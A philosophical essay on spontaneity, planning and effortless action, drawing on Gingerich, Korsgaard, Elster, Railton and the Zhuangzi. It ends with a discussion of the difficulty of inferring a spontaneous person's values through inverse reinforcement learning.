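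The third argument concerns death. The philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out that our lives seem brief and arbitrary when we look at them from outside, yet we go on caring about them. Gingerich thinks spontaneity offers some consolation. Peter's delight comes to him "as if inside his brain by another hand strings were pulled". If he identifies for a while with whatever is pulling them, he is no longer only the separate, planning person whose death he fears. Gingerich compares this with Nietzsche's theory of Greek tragedy, in which audiences briefly lost their sense of being individuals and went home consoled.

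This argument is speculative. The nearest thing to evidence in the dissertation is research in which psychiatrists gave hallucinogens to patients with late-stage cancer. Patients who took psilocybin often lost track of the boundary between themselves and other people, and could come to see death as less bad, but taking psilocybin is very different from walking through London. Gingerich also grants in the article that habit can bring a similar relief from planning and reflection, so the argument doesn't show what is special about spontaneity.

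Gingerich admits that spontaneous freedom can be morally dangerous. In Agnès Varda's film *Vagabond*, a young woman named Mona gives up office work to wander around the south of France with a tent. Other characters see something attractive in her freedom, and she prizes it herself. But she can't keep up a relationship for more than a few days, and she freezes to death alone in a ditch. Gingerich thinks that nobody could be spontaneous at every moment and still meet her obligations to other people, and Cimillo presumably neglected his own by leaving passengers waiting at his stops.

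### Korsgaard and the self-made agent

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's theory of action seems to leave no room for Peter's walk. As Gingerich presents it, a person makes herself into a single agent by deliberating. She endorses practical identities, such as mother, teacher or citizen, and each gives her laws about what to do. If the laws conflict, she must revise her identities until they fit together. Her actions then come from her as a whole, rather than from forces at work in her. She may change her mind only for a reason.

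Korsgaard illustrates failure with a student named Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, then stops at a shop to look for a book. Before he finds it, he meets a friend who takes him to a bar, where the noise gives him a headache. He goes home without having his beer, in too much pain to study. Korsgaard thinks finishing the beer would not have made him a better agent, because he would have done so only by luck.

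She argues that anyone who asks how to live is looking for reasons, and is therefore already committed to being one agent who can act on them. Being one agent also lets a person keep promises reliably. If a man torn between being a good neighbour and being a surfer promises to help paint a house on the first sunny day, he can only predict whether he will paint or surf.

Gingerich replies that Jeremy is intelligible. He has one body, one memory and one mouth, and most of us know someone like him. Jeremy would have been worse off if he had sat at his desk all evening and failed to study, since he would not even have seen his friend. Gingerich accepts that a divided person can't promise in Korsgaard's full sense, but thinks the neighbour may still get his house painted. His main objection is that someone who met Korsgaard's standard would always find that their endorsed identities had settled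 what to do, so they could never feel as Peter does.

The best reply on Korsgaard's behalf is that a person can endorse being spontaneous. Korsgaard allows that someone may choose to dance for the sheer joy of dancing. An artist could adopt an identity whose law is to paint whatever she feels moved to paint, and she would not contradict herself by painting something different the next day. Gingerich rejects this reply for two reasons. He thinks the law is too vague to determine what the artist should do. He also points out that Korsgaard would let her follow it only where it did not conflict with her other identities. Her deliberating self would still be authorising everything, and he thinks much of the value of spontaneity comes from giving up that control.

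The first reason seems weak. A law such as "on a free morning, go where you like unless somebody needs you" doesn't specify a street, but it does require Peter to put away his guidebook, and to stop if a child falls into the fountain. The second reason is stronger, because Peter enjoys escaping from his identities, and he could hardly enjoy this while checking that his walk was consistent with them. But he could authorise the walk beforehand without supervising himself during it. Gingerich also thinks that obligations can rightly override spontaneity, so he and Korsgaard would both have Peter rescue the child.

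They still disagree about whether Peter's turns are fully his own if he doesn't choose them by a principle he endorses. Peter feels both that he has escaped from himself and that he is the one who has escaped. Korsgaard could say that he is merely watching his impulses at work, but that better describes an addict who hates his craving than Peter, who is delighted with where his impulses take him.

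### Whether Peter only feels his freedom

In *Feeling Free*, Morgan (2025) doubts that Gingerich has found a new kind of freedom. He argues that Peter has the standard kind, which is tied to morality, and that the examples are distinctive only because the people in them feel it. This simpler view is attractive, since Peter would have been just as responsible for walking down the same avenues on a busier day. It also suggests that a man making coffee out of habit is as free as Peter but doesn't feel it.

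However, people can be vividly aware of their freedom without feeling as Peter does. A juror about to cast the deciding vote may be acutely aware that the choice is hers and that she will have to live with it, but she is unlikely to feel light-hearted. If she and Peter are feeling the same freedom, something else must explain the difference between them, and the obvious explanation is that Peter has no duty to carry out and no decision to make. Gingerich's conditions would then describe when people feel their freedom in this particular way, even if Morgan is right that it is not a further kind of freedom. Someone who valued the feeling would still have a reason to leave her morning unplanned.

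### A plan for every contingency

Decision theory appears to settle what a walker with a free afternoon should do. Suppose she can go to the park or the bookshops. On a dry day, the park is worth 9 to her if a band is playing and 3 if not. On a wet day, it is worth 4 with a band and 0 without. The bookshops are worth 5 on a dry day and 7 on a wet one. She can see the weather when she leaves the house, but she can't tell whether a band is playing and thinks the chances are even.

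| Weather | Park | Bookshops | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | ½ × 9 + ½ × 3 = 6 | 5 | Park |
| Wet | ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 | 7 | Bookshops |

She has two options in each of the two kinds of weather, so there are four possible plans, and only one is best in both. She can use the same method to decide what to do if the band has gone home, a friend rings, or the first bookshop is shut. With ten such contingencies and two options in each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans. Unless some options tie, exactly one is best given her utility function and beliefs. She could work it out in the morning and have nothing left to decide for the rest of the day.

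She would still not know where she was going to end up, because she doesn't know what the weather will do. But for her afternoon to be open, it would also have to be unplanned, and she has a plan for every way it could go. She would have some room to choose if her options were equally good or she could not compare them, but Peter can wander down one of his avenues even if neither is true of them.

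A defender of the theory could count the walker's whims among the contingencies. If turning left is worth more when she feels like turning left, her plan is to turn whichever way she feels like turning. This plan is complete, but it settles very little, since nobody knows yet what she will feel like doing. Like the artist's law of painting whatever she is moved to paint, it is harmless as a general permission. But if she checked her inclinations at each corner, as she might check the sky, and then looked up the best response, she would be back to listing options and utilities.

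### A plan and a description

Suppose the walker has never worked out what she would do in each situation, but a friend who knows her well has. Even if the friend's list matches the planner's entry for entry, the walker's afternoon is still unplanned, because the friend uses the list to predict what she will do, while a planner uses it to decide what to do. If the list rules out the park in the rain and the walker goes there anyway, the friend was wrong, whereas a planner who did the same would have departed from her plan. A representation theorem provides only the friend's kind of list, since the person it describes need not have decided anything beforehand.

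A plan can also destroy spontaneity when someone else holds it and carries it out. Gingerich shows this with four versions of Peter's stroll, adapted from an argument about moral responsibility by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes Peter take a particular route and feel delighted. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to do the same. In the third, the way his community raised him determines his route, though nobody intended him to take it. In the fourth, the past and the laws of nature determine it. Peter's brain and behaviour are identical in all four.

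Gingerich thinks Peter lacks originality only in the first two cases, where the neuroscientists have written a script for him. Peter would be disturbed to learn about the scientists, but probably not to learn that his upbringing had prepared him for mornings like this. A society that raised nearly everyone to have such mornings would seem like a utopia. On this view, a walk can be spontaneous even if its causes fully determine it, so a utility function that merely describes those causes or their results does not make it any less spontaneous.

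Hearing such a description can still be unsettling. Gingerich imagines proposing marriage one evening because it feels right. A demographer friend then tells him that he will be marrying at exactly the median age for people of his income, race and gender in his city. He feels estranged from his decision until he reminds himself that it was his. He contrasts this with the case of an employee who is wondering whether to resign when she sees an email showing that her boss will fire her next month. She may resign anyway, but her boss has already settled that she will leave.

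Gingerich thinks the proposal also lacks some spontaneous freedom, because other people's decisions over many years have shaped when and whether people marry. He reports that others don't share this reaction. Whoever is right about social norms, the demographer's figures didn't help cause the proposal. In the later article, Gingerich denies that being predictable in principle could take away an act's originality, but he leaves open whether an actual, detailed prediction could. If the walker's friend keeps her prediction to herself and doesn't interfere, the walker doesn't seem to have lost anything.

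### Scheduling a free afternoon

A planner may reply that she can have both by writing "free from two to five" in her diary. If an open afternoon is worth 8 to her and the best afternoon of planned outings is worth 6, she maximizes her utility by leaving the afternoon open. The family that kept one day of its holiday empty reasoned in much the same way.

The planner can secure many of the conditions for spontaneity by declining invitations, finding someone to collect the children, and making sure she can afford to do nothing useful. Gingerich stresses how much such conditions matter, using the example of Mohammad Ashraf, a day labourer in Delhi whose life the journalist Aman Sethi recorded in *A Free Man*. Ashraf works on dangerous building sites until he has some money, spends it, and may then take a train to another city. He values this freedom greatly but says it comes only from solitude.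 Most people in his position would feel more anxious than free. Gingerich therefore thinks that help with childcare and protection from poverty would let many more people be spontaneous without giving up so much. He also counts deciding what to do with a day off as a real, if modest, case of spontaneity, so a single afternoon can qualify.

But the planner gets her free afternoon only by leaving her plan incomplete. If she also worked out the best thing to do in every contingency between two and five, she would fill the afternoon again. She can use her function to compare an open afternoon with a planned one, as long as she doesn't use it to decide how to spend the open one.

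Scheduling also leaves out the spontaneity of abandoning a schedule. Cimillo could have booked a fortnight in Florida and swum there at midnight, but he would not have turned south on a working day with no idea how far he would go. An empty diary also doesn't guarantee that the planner will feel free at two o'clock. She may be bored or worried about the work she has put off. Gingerich thinks that games and other practices can help bring about the experience, but that nobody can have it at will.

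## Trying to be spontaneous

The planner with a free afternoon can clear her diary, but she can't decide to feel free when two o'clock comes. Feeling free, falling asleep and being sincere all seem to become harder when a person tries to bring them about.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined such cases in *States that are essentially by-products*, a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). A state is essentially a by-product, in his sense, if it can come about only through actions aimed at something else, because trying to reach it prevents it. Fitness can be a by-product of cycling to work to save the fare, but it is not essentially one, because people can also get fit by setting out to.

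### Sleep, sincerity and two fallacies

Elster quotes the psychiatrist Leslie Farber, who observed that people can will going to bed but not sleeping. Someone who lies awake may try to empty his mind, but the effort keeps him awake. He may then read a book, pretending to have given up while secretly hoping that this will put him to sleep. In Elster's account, he falls asleep, if at all, only after he has really given up.

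Sincerity is elusive for a different reason than sleep. In an earlier article with the same title (1981), Elster mocks the writer who wants to be remembered for the unrivalled sincerity of his diary, and compares him to someone who hopes to be well known as an anonymous donor. The insomniac's obstacle is physical, so a pill might work even while he was trying to sleep, but it couldn't make the diary sincere as long as the writer chose each confession for how sincere it would look.

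Spontaneity involves both kinds of obstacle. Watching yourself for signs of spontaneity makes you tense, and if you do something because it would be spontaneous, you are already carrying out a plan. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, presents Elster's point as a logical one: nobody can will to be natural or spontaneous, just as nobody can will an absence of will.

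Elster thought people make two mistakes about states that are by-products. The moral fallacy is to try to bring about such a state because it is desirable. The intellectual fallacy is to see that someone has reached the state and infer that he did so on purpose, when his success is a sign that he wasn't trying.

Anyone who reads a utility function as an explanation risks committing the intellectual fallacy. A function that assigns a high number to aimless playing fits the retired teacher's choices, but an observer would be wrong to conclude that he plays in order to be aimless.

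Elster found the same problem between people. A father who orders his daughter to be spontaneous asks for something she can't provide by obeying. A guest who acts carefree to impress others will probably fail if anyone notices why he is doing it. He might win their admiration by faking it well, but he would be no more carefree than before.

### Rocking oneself to sleep

Even if nobody can be spontaneous at will, people might become spontaneous indirectly by arranging the right conditions. Elster considered this an important objection. He accepted that indirect methods sometimes work but doubted that they work as widely as people hope.

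Elster worried that a method may depend on the effort it has to remove. He described rocking himself to sleep in a hammock. Just as he was dropping off, his body became too relaxed to keep rocking, so he woke and had to start again. He also had a doubt about Pascal's advice that people who could not believe in God should behave as believers do until belief came. Elster argued that this works only if they forget why they started, because it is hard to go on believing something while thinking that you believe it only because you decided to.

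Clinicians face this problem when they treat insomnia. Espie's *Paradoxical Intention Therapy* describes a treatment based on the idea that paying attention to sleep and trying to sleep both inhibit it. The therapist first asks the patient how a good sleeper falls asleep. Good sleepers do nothing in particular, but the patient has usually spent months or years looking for a technique. He is then asked to lie comfortably in bed and try to stay awake. He knows the aim is to sleep, but this need not defeat the exercise, because trying to stay awake gives him something to do other than trying to sleep.

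The political philosopher Brian Barry thought Elster had exaggerated the difficulty. Elster doubted that anyone self-centred enough to visit Calcutta in order to feel his duty to humanity could be moved by what he saw there. Barry replied, in a review of *Sour Grapes* for the London Review of Books, that people manage their feelings this way all the time, by seeking out upsetting experiences or avoiding them.

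His other example is jury service, which Tocqueville valued mainly for educating the jurors. Elster claimed that this effect would be spoilt if the jurors thought it was the main purpose of the trial. Barry agreed that they must take the verdict seriously, but saw no reason they couldn't also believe that the main point of doing so was to become better citizens. He seems right, provided they think about the evidence during the trial and not about their own improvement. Nguyen's striving players do something similar when they put their ulterior purpose out of mind.

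### Mending a bicycle together

Suppose a shy man would like to know a new colleague better, and an evening of easy conversation would be worth 10 to him. If he invites the colleague for a drink and watches himself for signs that the talk is flowing, the chance of easy conversation is 0.1. If they mend a bicycle together and he attends to the bicycle, the chance is 0.6. The repair is worth 3 to him whatever they talk about.

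| How he spends the evening | Worth of the repair | Expected worth of the conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a drink and monitoring himself | 0 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 1 |
| Mending the bicycle and attending to it | 3 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 9 |
| Mending the bicycle and monitoring himself | 3 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 4 |

Expected utility theory can handle this case. A maximiser who compares 1 with 9 will get out the spanners, even if he mainly wants easy conversation. Elster's claim that such states can never come about intentionally is therefore too strong, unless it refers only to direct attempts. Although the man can't produce easy conversation by trying to converse easily, he can deliberately make it six times as likely.

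However, he gets the full 9 only if the aim of easy conversation stops guiding his attention once the repair begins. If he mends the bicycle while listening anxiously for pauses, he gets only 4. He can't choose which of these evenings he will have, only whether to start the repair. If q is the chance that he then forgets about himself, the repair is worth 9q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 5q. If seeing a film instead would be worth 6, he should mend the bicycle only when q is above 0.4. A man who knows how self-conscious he is might reasonably choose the film.

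He can improve his chances by choosing a job that might absorb his attention, such as fixing a jammed gear. Polishing the frame would leave him plenty of attention for worrying about the conversation.

### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

The philosopher Peter Railton defended this way of pursuing an aim in "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984). Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading a life that has the best results, and makes decisions in whatever way serves that end. This doesn't require working out the likely results of each act before choosing, and often it means not thinking about overall results at all.

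Railton compares such a person to a competitive tennis player who discovers that his obsession with winning is making him play badly. To win, he has to care more about the game and less about the score. In another of Railton's examples, Juan lives apart from his wife, Linda. When she seems low, he makes an extra trip to see her, although the fare might have done more good if he had given it to Oxfam. Railton allows that the trip may be wrong by consequentialist standards. But Juan may still have the character a consequentialist should want him to have, because a man who could easily put such feelings aside might do less good over his life.

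The aim of doing good still has a role in Juan's life. Railton requires that Juan would try to live differently if he came to think that the results did not justify his way of life. The philosophers Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley objected in 1995 that this condition spoils friendship. Someone who would give you up as soon as the friendship stopped serving the general good doesn't seem to be much of a friend, even if that never happens.

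This objection is stronger for friendship than for the evening with the bicycle. Each friend cares about what would make the other leave, but easy conversation depends mainly on whether the man is thinking about himself. He can be disposed to reconsider without this interrupting the conversation, just as a parent can talk happily at dinner without listening for the baby and still hear the baby cry.

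If keeping watch does take up some attention, the man has to decide whether it is worth doing. Suppose that checking the conversation now and then lowers the chance that it becomes easy from 0.6 to 0.5. The evening is then worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, or 1 less than before. But checking also lets him notice when the conversation isn't working and suggest going to hear a band instead. If that would add 2 to each evening when the conversation fails, the total returns to 9. If it would add less than 2, he would do better not to check.

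A sophisticated maximiser could calculate how often to check, but he would do best to calculate it before his colleague arrives, because doing so during the evening is itself a way of checking.

### Cook Ding and effortless action

Elster and Railton both suggest ways to keep an aim from interfering during an evening or a marriage. Early Chinese thinkers wanted to act without effort or self-consciousness all their lives. They eventually called this ideal wu wei, which literally means "without doing". The best-known description of it is a story in the *Zhuangzi*, a collection traditionally attributed to a fourth-century BC thinker.

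A cook named Ding is cutting up an ox for Lord Wenhui. His hands, shoulders, feet and knees move in rhythm, as if he were dancing. When the lord praises his skill, Ding puts down the knife and says that what he cares about is the Way, which goes beyond skill. At first he saw nothing but the ox. After three years he no longer saw it as a whole. Now he works by spirit instead of sight, and guides the blade through the gaps between the joints. An ordinary cook hacks and needs a new knife every month, while a good cook cuts and needs one every year. Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years to cut up thousands of oxen, and it is still as sharp as if it had just come from the whetstone.

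Even so, he sometimes reaches a complicated place where the parts of the ox come together. He sees the difficulty, warns himself to be careful, slows down and moves the blade very slightly until the meat falls away. Then he stands and looks around with satisfaction, wipes the knife and puts it away. Lord Wenhui says he has learned from this how to care for life.

Slingerland (2000), in *Effortless Action*, argues that wu wei refers to a person's state of mind, not how much she does. She follows her inclinations without inner struggle, yet her actions suit the situation. She concentrates, responds flexibly and may even stop to weigh her options, but does so with ease. The cook's pause at the complicated place is therefore part of wu wei.

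The pause also shows how someone can still be guided by an aim without it getting in the way. Ding slows down because he notices something about the ox, not because he has been checking how effortlessly he is working. Likewise, the shy man can notice that his colleague looks cold or that the chain has slipped, and respond without wondering whether he is being spontaneous.

Slingerland considers wu wei a religious ideal, shared by Confucians and Daoists, of living in harmony with an order that exists independently of anyone's wishes. This makes it different from acting on a whim. Ding has to find the gaps in the ox, while Peter Walsh's spontaneous freedom in Trafalgar Square doesn't require him to walk anywhere in particular. Slingerland also contrasts wu wei with Csikszentmihalyi's "flow", the absorption of someone whose skills are fully stretched, which feels similar but doesn't depend on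 such an order, so a burglar could experience it while picking locks.

Scholars disagree about whether Ding's skill is the point of the story. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unskilled Zhuangzi* that the oldest part of the book, the Inner Chapters, criticises skill at least as often as it celebrates it. He suggests that the story may praise the knife's passivity. The Inner Chapters also praise a huge tree that has survived because its wood is useless. *Butcher Ding* reads Ding's story and similar ones as lessons in meditation, and treats the practical success in them as a "collateral result" of free action. If this reading is right, the knife's sharpness is a by-product in the ordinary sense, and a cook who took up effortless action to keep his knife sharp would have missed the lesson.

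### The paradox of trying not to try

Chinese thinkers who recommended wu wei thought that hardly anyone had achieved it, so people had to work towards it. Slingerland calls the problem of how someone can try not to try the paradox of wu wei. He argues that much of early Chinese thought developed as a series of answers to it. The historian of philosophy David Nivison had found the same paradox in early Confucian ideas about virtue, which a person could acquire only without consciously trying to.

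One group of thinkers, including Laozi, Zhuangzi and the Confucian Mencius, held that people are already good, at least potentially, and only need to let their goodness develop. Slingerland calls them internalists. They had to explain why people who are good at heart so often behave badly. Mencius's view also risked making the rites and classics of his own tradition unnecessary. All the internalists sometimes fell back on recommending particular practices, which suggests that letting go was not enough.

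Externalists such as the Confucian Xunzi, and probably Confucius himself, thought that people cannot reach wu wei unaided and need long training in ritual and the classics. Xunzi then had to explain how the sages who invented morality, who were human too, had managed without such training. A harder question was how performing the rites without sincere feeling could make anyone good. Confucius warned against the "village worthy", who observes every outward form of virtue but lacks the right feelings, and called him a thief of virtue. To explain why anyone took up the rites at all, Xunzi had to assume that people naturally dislike disorder, which is close to what the internalists believed.

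Slingerland uses the piano to show why virtue is harder to teach than skill. A beginner can practise dull exercises against her inclinations and still become a fine pianist. Thinking about lunch while she plays a moving sonata doesn't make the performance worse. But someone who gives money to the poor only to look good has not acted generously. Aristotle made the same distinction between crafts, where only the product has to be right, and virtues, where the person must also be in the right state.

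The teacher's neighbour wanted to play without an aim, so for her, playing the piano was more like a virtue than a craft. Even if a recording of her practice sounded exactly like the teacher's improvising, she would still not have what she wanted.

Slingerland concludes that the paradox is real and that every solution will run into trouble. Zen Buddhists later had the same dispute when they argued about whether enlightenment comes suddenly or gradually. But the paradox is not a strict contradiction, because a person can try for years and later act without effort, as Ding did. It is still uncertain whether the effort will ever become unnecessary. A person who trains to be virtuous may also do so for the wrong reason, such as to be admired, and keep acting for that reason once she no longer has to think about it.

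### Velleman on the expert who stops watching himself

Velleman (2007), in *The Way of the Wanton*, connects this ideal with an account of what makes someone a person. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had used "wanton" for a creature that acts on its desires without caring which of them it acts on. For Frankfurt, persons differ from wantons because they do care. An addict, for example, may want the drug and also want not to be moved by that desire.

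Velleman points out that reflecting on a desire distances a person from it. Someone may be so absorbed in peeling an orange that he realises only afterwards how thirsty he was. Someone else may peel it calmly, aware of her thirst. A third person may be so preoccupied with his thirst that he forgets to look for a drink. Velleman thinks that a person can partly close the distance by identifying with a desire in Frankfurt's sense, but can eliminate it only by becoming so engrossed in what he is doing that he stops reflecting.

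The *Zhuangzi* recommends this kind of absorption. Before Woodworker Qing carves, he forgets about rewards, then about praise and blame, and finally that he has a body and four limbs. While carving, he resembles a wanton because he isn't supervising his desires. But an ordinary wanton never learned to supervise them, whereas on Velleman's account the expert first learns to regulate himself and then no longer needs to.

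The expert's history affects what he can do next. Ding can still warn himself to be careful, unlike a creature that never learned to regulate itself. But he doesn't have to do this all the time, just as a fluent speaker doesn't have to think about grammar until a sentence goes wrong.

### Before reason or beyond it

Infants and wantons don't deliberate either, so someone might mistake them for sages, or a sage for an infant. The American writer Ken Wilber called this mistake the pre/trans fallacy in a 1980 essay. He thought people develop from a prerational stage through a rational one to a transrational one, and that the first and last are easy to confuse because neither consists of reasoning. Wilber accused Freud of reducing mystical experience to a return to infancy, and Jung and the Romantics of mistaking infantile states for spiritual ones.

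Someone can accept the warning without accepting that a higher stage exists. The warning is most useful against people who claim to have reached one. If a spiritual teacher insults his students and says he has gone beyond ordinary judgement, the students need a way to tell whether that is true or he just has poor judgement.

How spontaneity feels to someone doesn't help much in judging whether he has passed beyond an ability or simply lacks it, since a toddler and a master may be equally free of self-doubt. His history is better evidence, because nobody can pass beyond an ability he never had. But people can lose abilities or stop bothering to use them, so years of training don't prove that he is now acting well.

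Results are a better guide where there is a clear standard. Anyone can see whether Ding's knife is still sharp or whether a cabinet's doors close. Slingerland reports that early Chinese thinkers believed there was similar evidence for wu wei as a whole, because a person who achieved it gained a visible power to attract others. The sage-king Shun supposedly brought order to the world just by reverently facing south. The power to attract others is a poor test for the students, since unscrupulous people can have a lot of it too.

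The most useful test of whether a teacher has surpassed ordinary judgement may be what he does when something goes wrong. Cook Ding, in the Zhuangzi, slows down when he reaches a complicated place in the ox he is carving. An improvising musician whose partner loses the beat will listen and simplify. If a student bursts into tears, a teacher who has mastered ordinary judgement should be able to stop, see what he has done, and give reasons that she could assess. If he can't, or if he treats every request for reasons as a sign that the student is less advanced, his students have no grounds for thinking that he has surpassed anything.

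This test shows only that someone still has the ability to deliberate, not that he does better without using it. Two friends skimming stones would pass, because they would stop if a swimmer appeared, but we needn't credit them with a higher state. Showing that someone has surpassed deliberation would require comparing him with a person who deliberates over the same task. We can make that comparison for butchering oxen, but it is much harder to make for a way of life.

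Suppose the teacher and a reckless impostor say the same things to the same students on most days. We can't tell them apart with a utility function fitted to these easy cases, because the same function will fit them both until a student gets hurt.

### The billiard player

An economist may reply that none of this matters to utility theory, because the theory doesn't claim that people think about utilities. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage gave the classic version of this defence in "The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk" (1948). They suggested that the best way to predict an expert billiard player's shots might be to assume that he plays as if he knew the relevant formulas, could judge angles exactly by eye, and could calculate instantly. Nobody believes that he does. But the hypothesis could hold even if he had never studied mathematics, because he would have to get roughly the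 same results as the formulas to be an expert. Similarly, people might choose as if they were calculating expected utility.

The defence succeeds on the tests of fit and prediction, at least for ordinary shots. It also lets a formal model describe Ding, since we might predict his cuts by working out the path of least resistance through an ox. The fact that an expert doesn't calculate is therefore no objection to describing him with a calculation.

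But the model may predict less well when conditions change. Suppose someone replaces the cushions with bouncier ones and tells the player exactly how much bouncier they are. A player who really used the formulas could adjust his first shot, while the expert would probably need a few attempts. If the shy man became anxious about his stroke, he might miss shots he could easily make when he wasn't thinking about it. To predict that, the model would need a term for where he directs his attention, which the laws of motion don't include.

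The comparison also makes utility theory look stronger than it is. The formulas come from physics, so an observer can work out the right shot before the player takes it, and a player whose shots don't fit them will lose. When a woman wanders through a city, there is usually no separate standard for the right street, and she has no opponent to beat her if she chooses badly. An observer has to estimate her utility function from her earlier choices, and the estimate will predict her next ones only if she goes on choosing in the same way.

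The defence only partly explains the player's shots. The formulas show why a shot works, and the player's wish to win explains why he wants one that works, but neither explains how he finds it. Friedman and Savage thought a theory didn't need to explain this if its predictions were good enough, which is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict where the ball will go.

The defence does not address the test of guidance. A beginner who tried to solve the equations before each shot would hold up the game, though her coach might use them to show her where to aim. If she calculated the angle and hit the ball along it, the ball would go in just as it does for the expert. But the teacher's neighbour could not become aimless by making aimlessness her goal.

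## Inferring a playful person's values in AI research

The teacher's neighbour might do better if somebody else used the utility function on her behalf. A machine programmed with her values could put away the sheet music and silence her phone, and she could sit down at the piano without thinking about being aimless. But the machine's designers would first have to find out what she values, and she may not be able to tell them. AI researchers have therefore tried to infer people's values from their behaviour.

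In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in whatever way brings the most reward, where the reward is a number attached to each situation and action. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards. It starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make sense of it. Since people make mistakes, the method also needs an assumption about how well they pursue what they value. The usual one is that a person is more likely to choose better options but doesn't always do so:

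P(c) ∝ exp(βu(c)).

Here P(c) is the chance that she chooses option c, and u(c) is its utility. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random. As β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

### A child who takes the long way

Suppose a child, like those in Chu and Schulz's experiment, can walk straight to a sticker or follow a spiral on the floor to reach it. An observer estimates that the direct route is worth 4 to the child and the spiral 2, because both end at the same sticker and the spiral takes more steps. The child follows the spiral eight times in ten.

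If β were 2, she would follow the spiral only about twice in a hundred trips. Even if β were 0, she would follow it only half the time. Four spirals for every direct trip requires exp(β(2 − 4)) = 4, so β is about −0.69. With a negative β, she is more likely to choose an option the worse it is, so she appears to seek out costs.

The observer may instead have left out something she values. If β is 2 and following the spiral gives her a bonus b, then exp(2(2 + b − 4)) = 4, and b is 2.69. On this reading she chooses fairly well, and the spiral is worth 4.69 to her.

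Both readings fit her choices, but they predict different behavior when lunch is ready. Suppose being late lowers the spiral's value by another 2 but doesn't change the direct route's.

| Reading | β | Bonus for the spiral | Spirals at leisure | Spirals in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She seeks costs | −0.69 | 0 | 80% | 94% |
| She enjoys the spiral | 2 | 2.69 | 80% | 7% |

If a child seeks costs, she should like the spiral even more when it makes her late. Common sense favours the bonus explanation, as does the finding that none of the children fetching stickers for the experimenter took the long way.

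The observer's choice of β = 2 was arbitrary. A β of 1 with a bonus of 3.39 fits the leisurely trips equally well, and implies that she will follow the spiral 35 per cent of the time when she is late. Watching her in both situations can determine both β and the bonus, as long as hurrying doesn't end the game. If she stops playing when somebody calls her to lunch, the bonus disappears, and an observer who still assumed it would conclude that she had suddenly become very good at choosing.

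### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

The late lunch separates these readings, but it can't separate every pair. Reversing all the signs for the child who enjoys the spiral makes β −2, the direct route worth −4 and the spiral worth −4.69. The formula depends only on β multiplied by u, which hasn't changed, so it gives the same probabilities as before in every situation, hurried or not. But under this reading, the child dislikes the spiral more than the direct route and reliably picks it because of that. A machine built to help the first child would leave the spiral on the floor, but if its designers accepted the reversed reading, it would carry her straight to the stickers.

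Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. Even if an AI already knew what she would do in every situation, so that more observation wouldn't help, her behaviour would be compatible with any reward. This is because one possible planner ignores the reward and simply produces that behaviour. The child's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving spirals, hating them, or caring only about something unrelated.

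The natural response is Occam's razor, which tells us to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Unfortunately, some absurd readings are very short:

- The child values nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.
- She values doing exactly what she does in each situation, and always chooses the act with the highest immediate reward.
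- She values avoiding exactly what she does, and always chooses the act with the lowest immediate reward.

Any reading has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Each of these three adds only a few lines to that program. Reversing the signs of a sensible reading also adds very little. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible reading was a single symbol.)

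Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible reading will be more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each of a person's biases and how strong it is. In one experiment they describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, a difference that a sensible reading would need to include. The reading would also depend on who was judging, because people disagree about which choices are mistakes and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

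The weekly table of drinks treated each choice as a preference for that choice, just as one might describe a child as valuing exactly what she does. The theorem shows that requiring a simple model does not solve this problem when the model can also vary how well a person pursues her values. The three-number function for tea and coffee avoided the problem only because we assumed that the drinker was choosing what she liked.

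### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Adults who see a child walk round a spiral don't usually wonder whether she hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For example, we might assume that a healthy five-year-old can cross a room competently, so if she takes the long way every day, she probably wants to. Her laughter would also be evidence of what she wants, but only if we assume children laugh more when they get what they want.

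Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption called resource rationality, which is that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Many apparent mistakes make sense under this assumption. Acting from habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. The child with the reversed signs makes much less sense, because reliably finding the worst route takes as much thought as finding the best one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think their assumption may therefore avoid the problem that simplicity could not solve.

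Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach to inferring preferences suits spontaneous people less well. It gives more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, and ties preferences to how they would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count as an advantage. Suppose a woman wanders wherever she likes on nine free afternoons, and on the tenth thinks for an hour and goes to a museum. A machine that gave most weight to the tenth afternoon might treat the other nine as lapses and book more museum visits. A decision made after an hour's thought is good evidence of what she wants from a pension, but on a free afternoon she may want a break from that kind of thinking. The designers could make an exception for free afternoons, but only if they already knew that she valued not deliberating.

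### Boredom and fragile value

A utility function may be the right thing to look for even if it is hard to infer. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that human values are complicated, and that an AI would need a utility function containing a great deal of information to act well without further advice. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake. The list includes freedom, self-expression, adventure and novelty, as well as health, knowledge and friendship.

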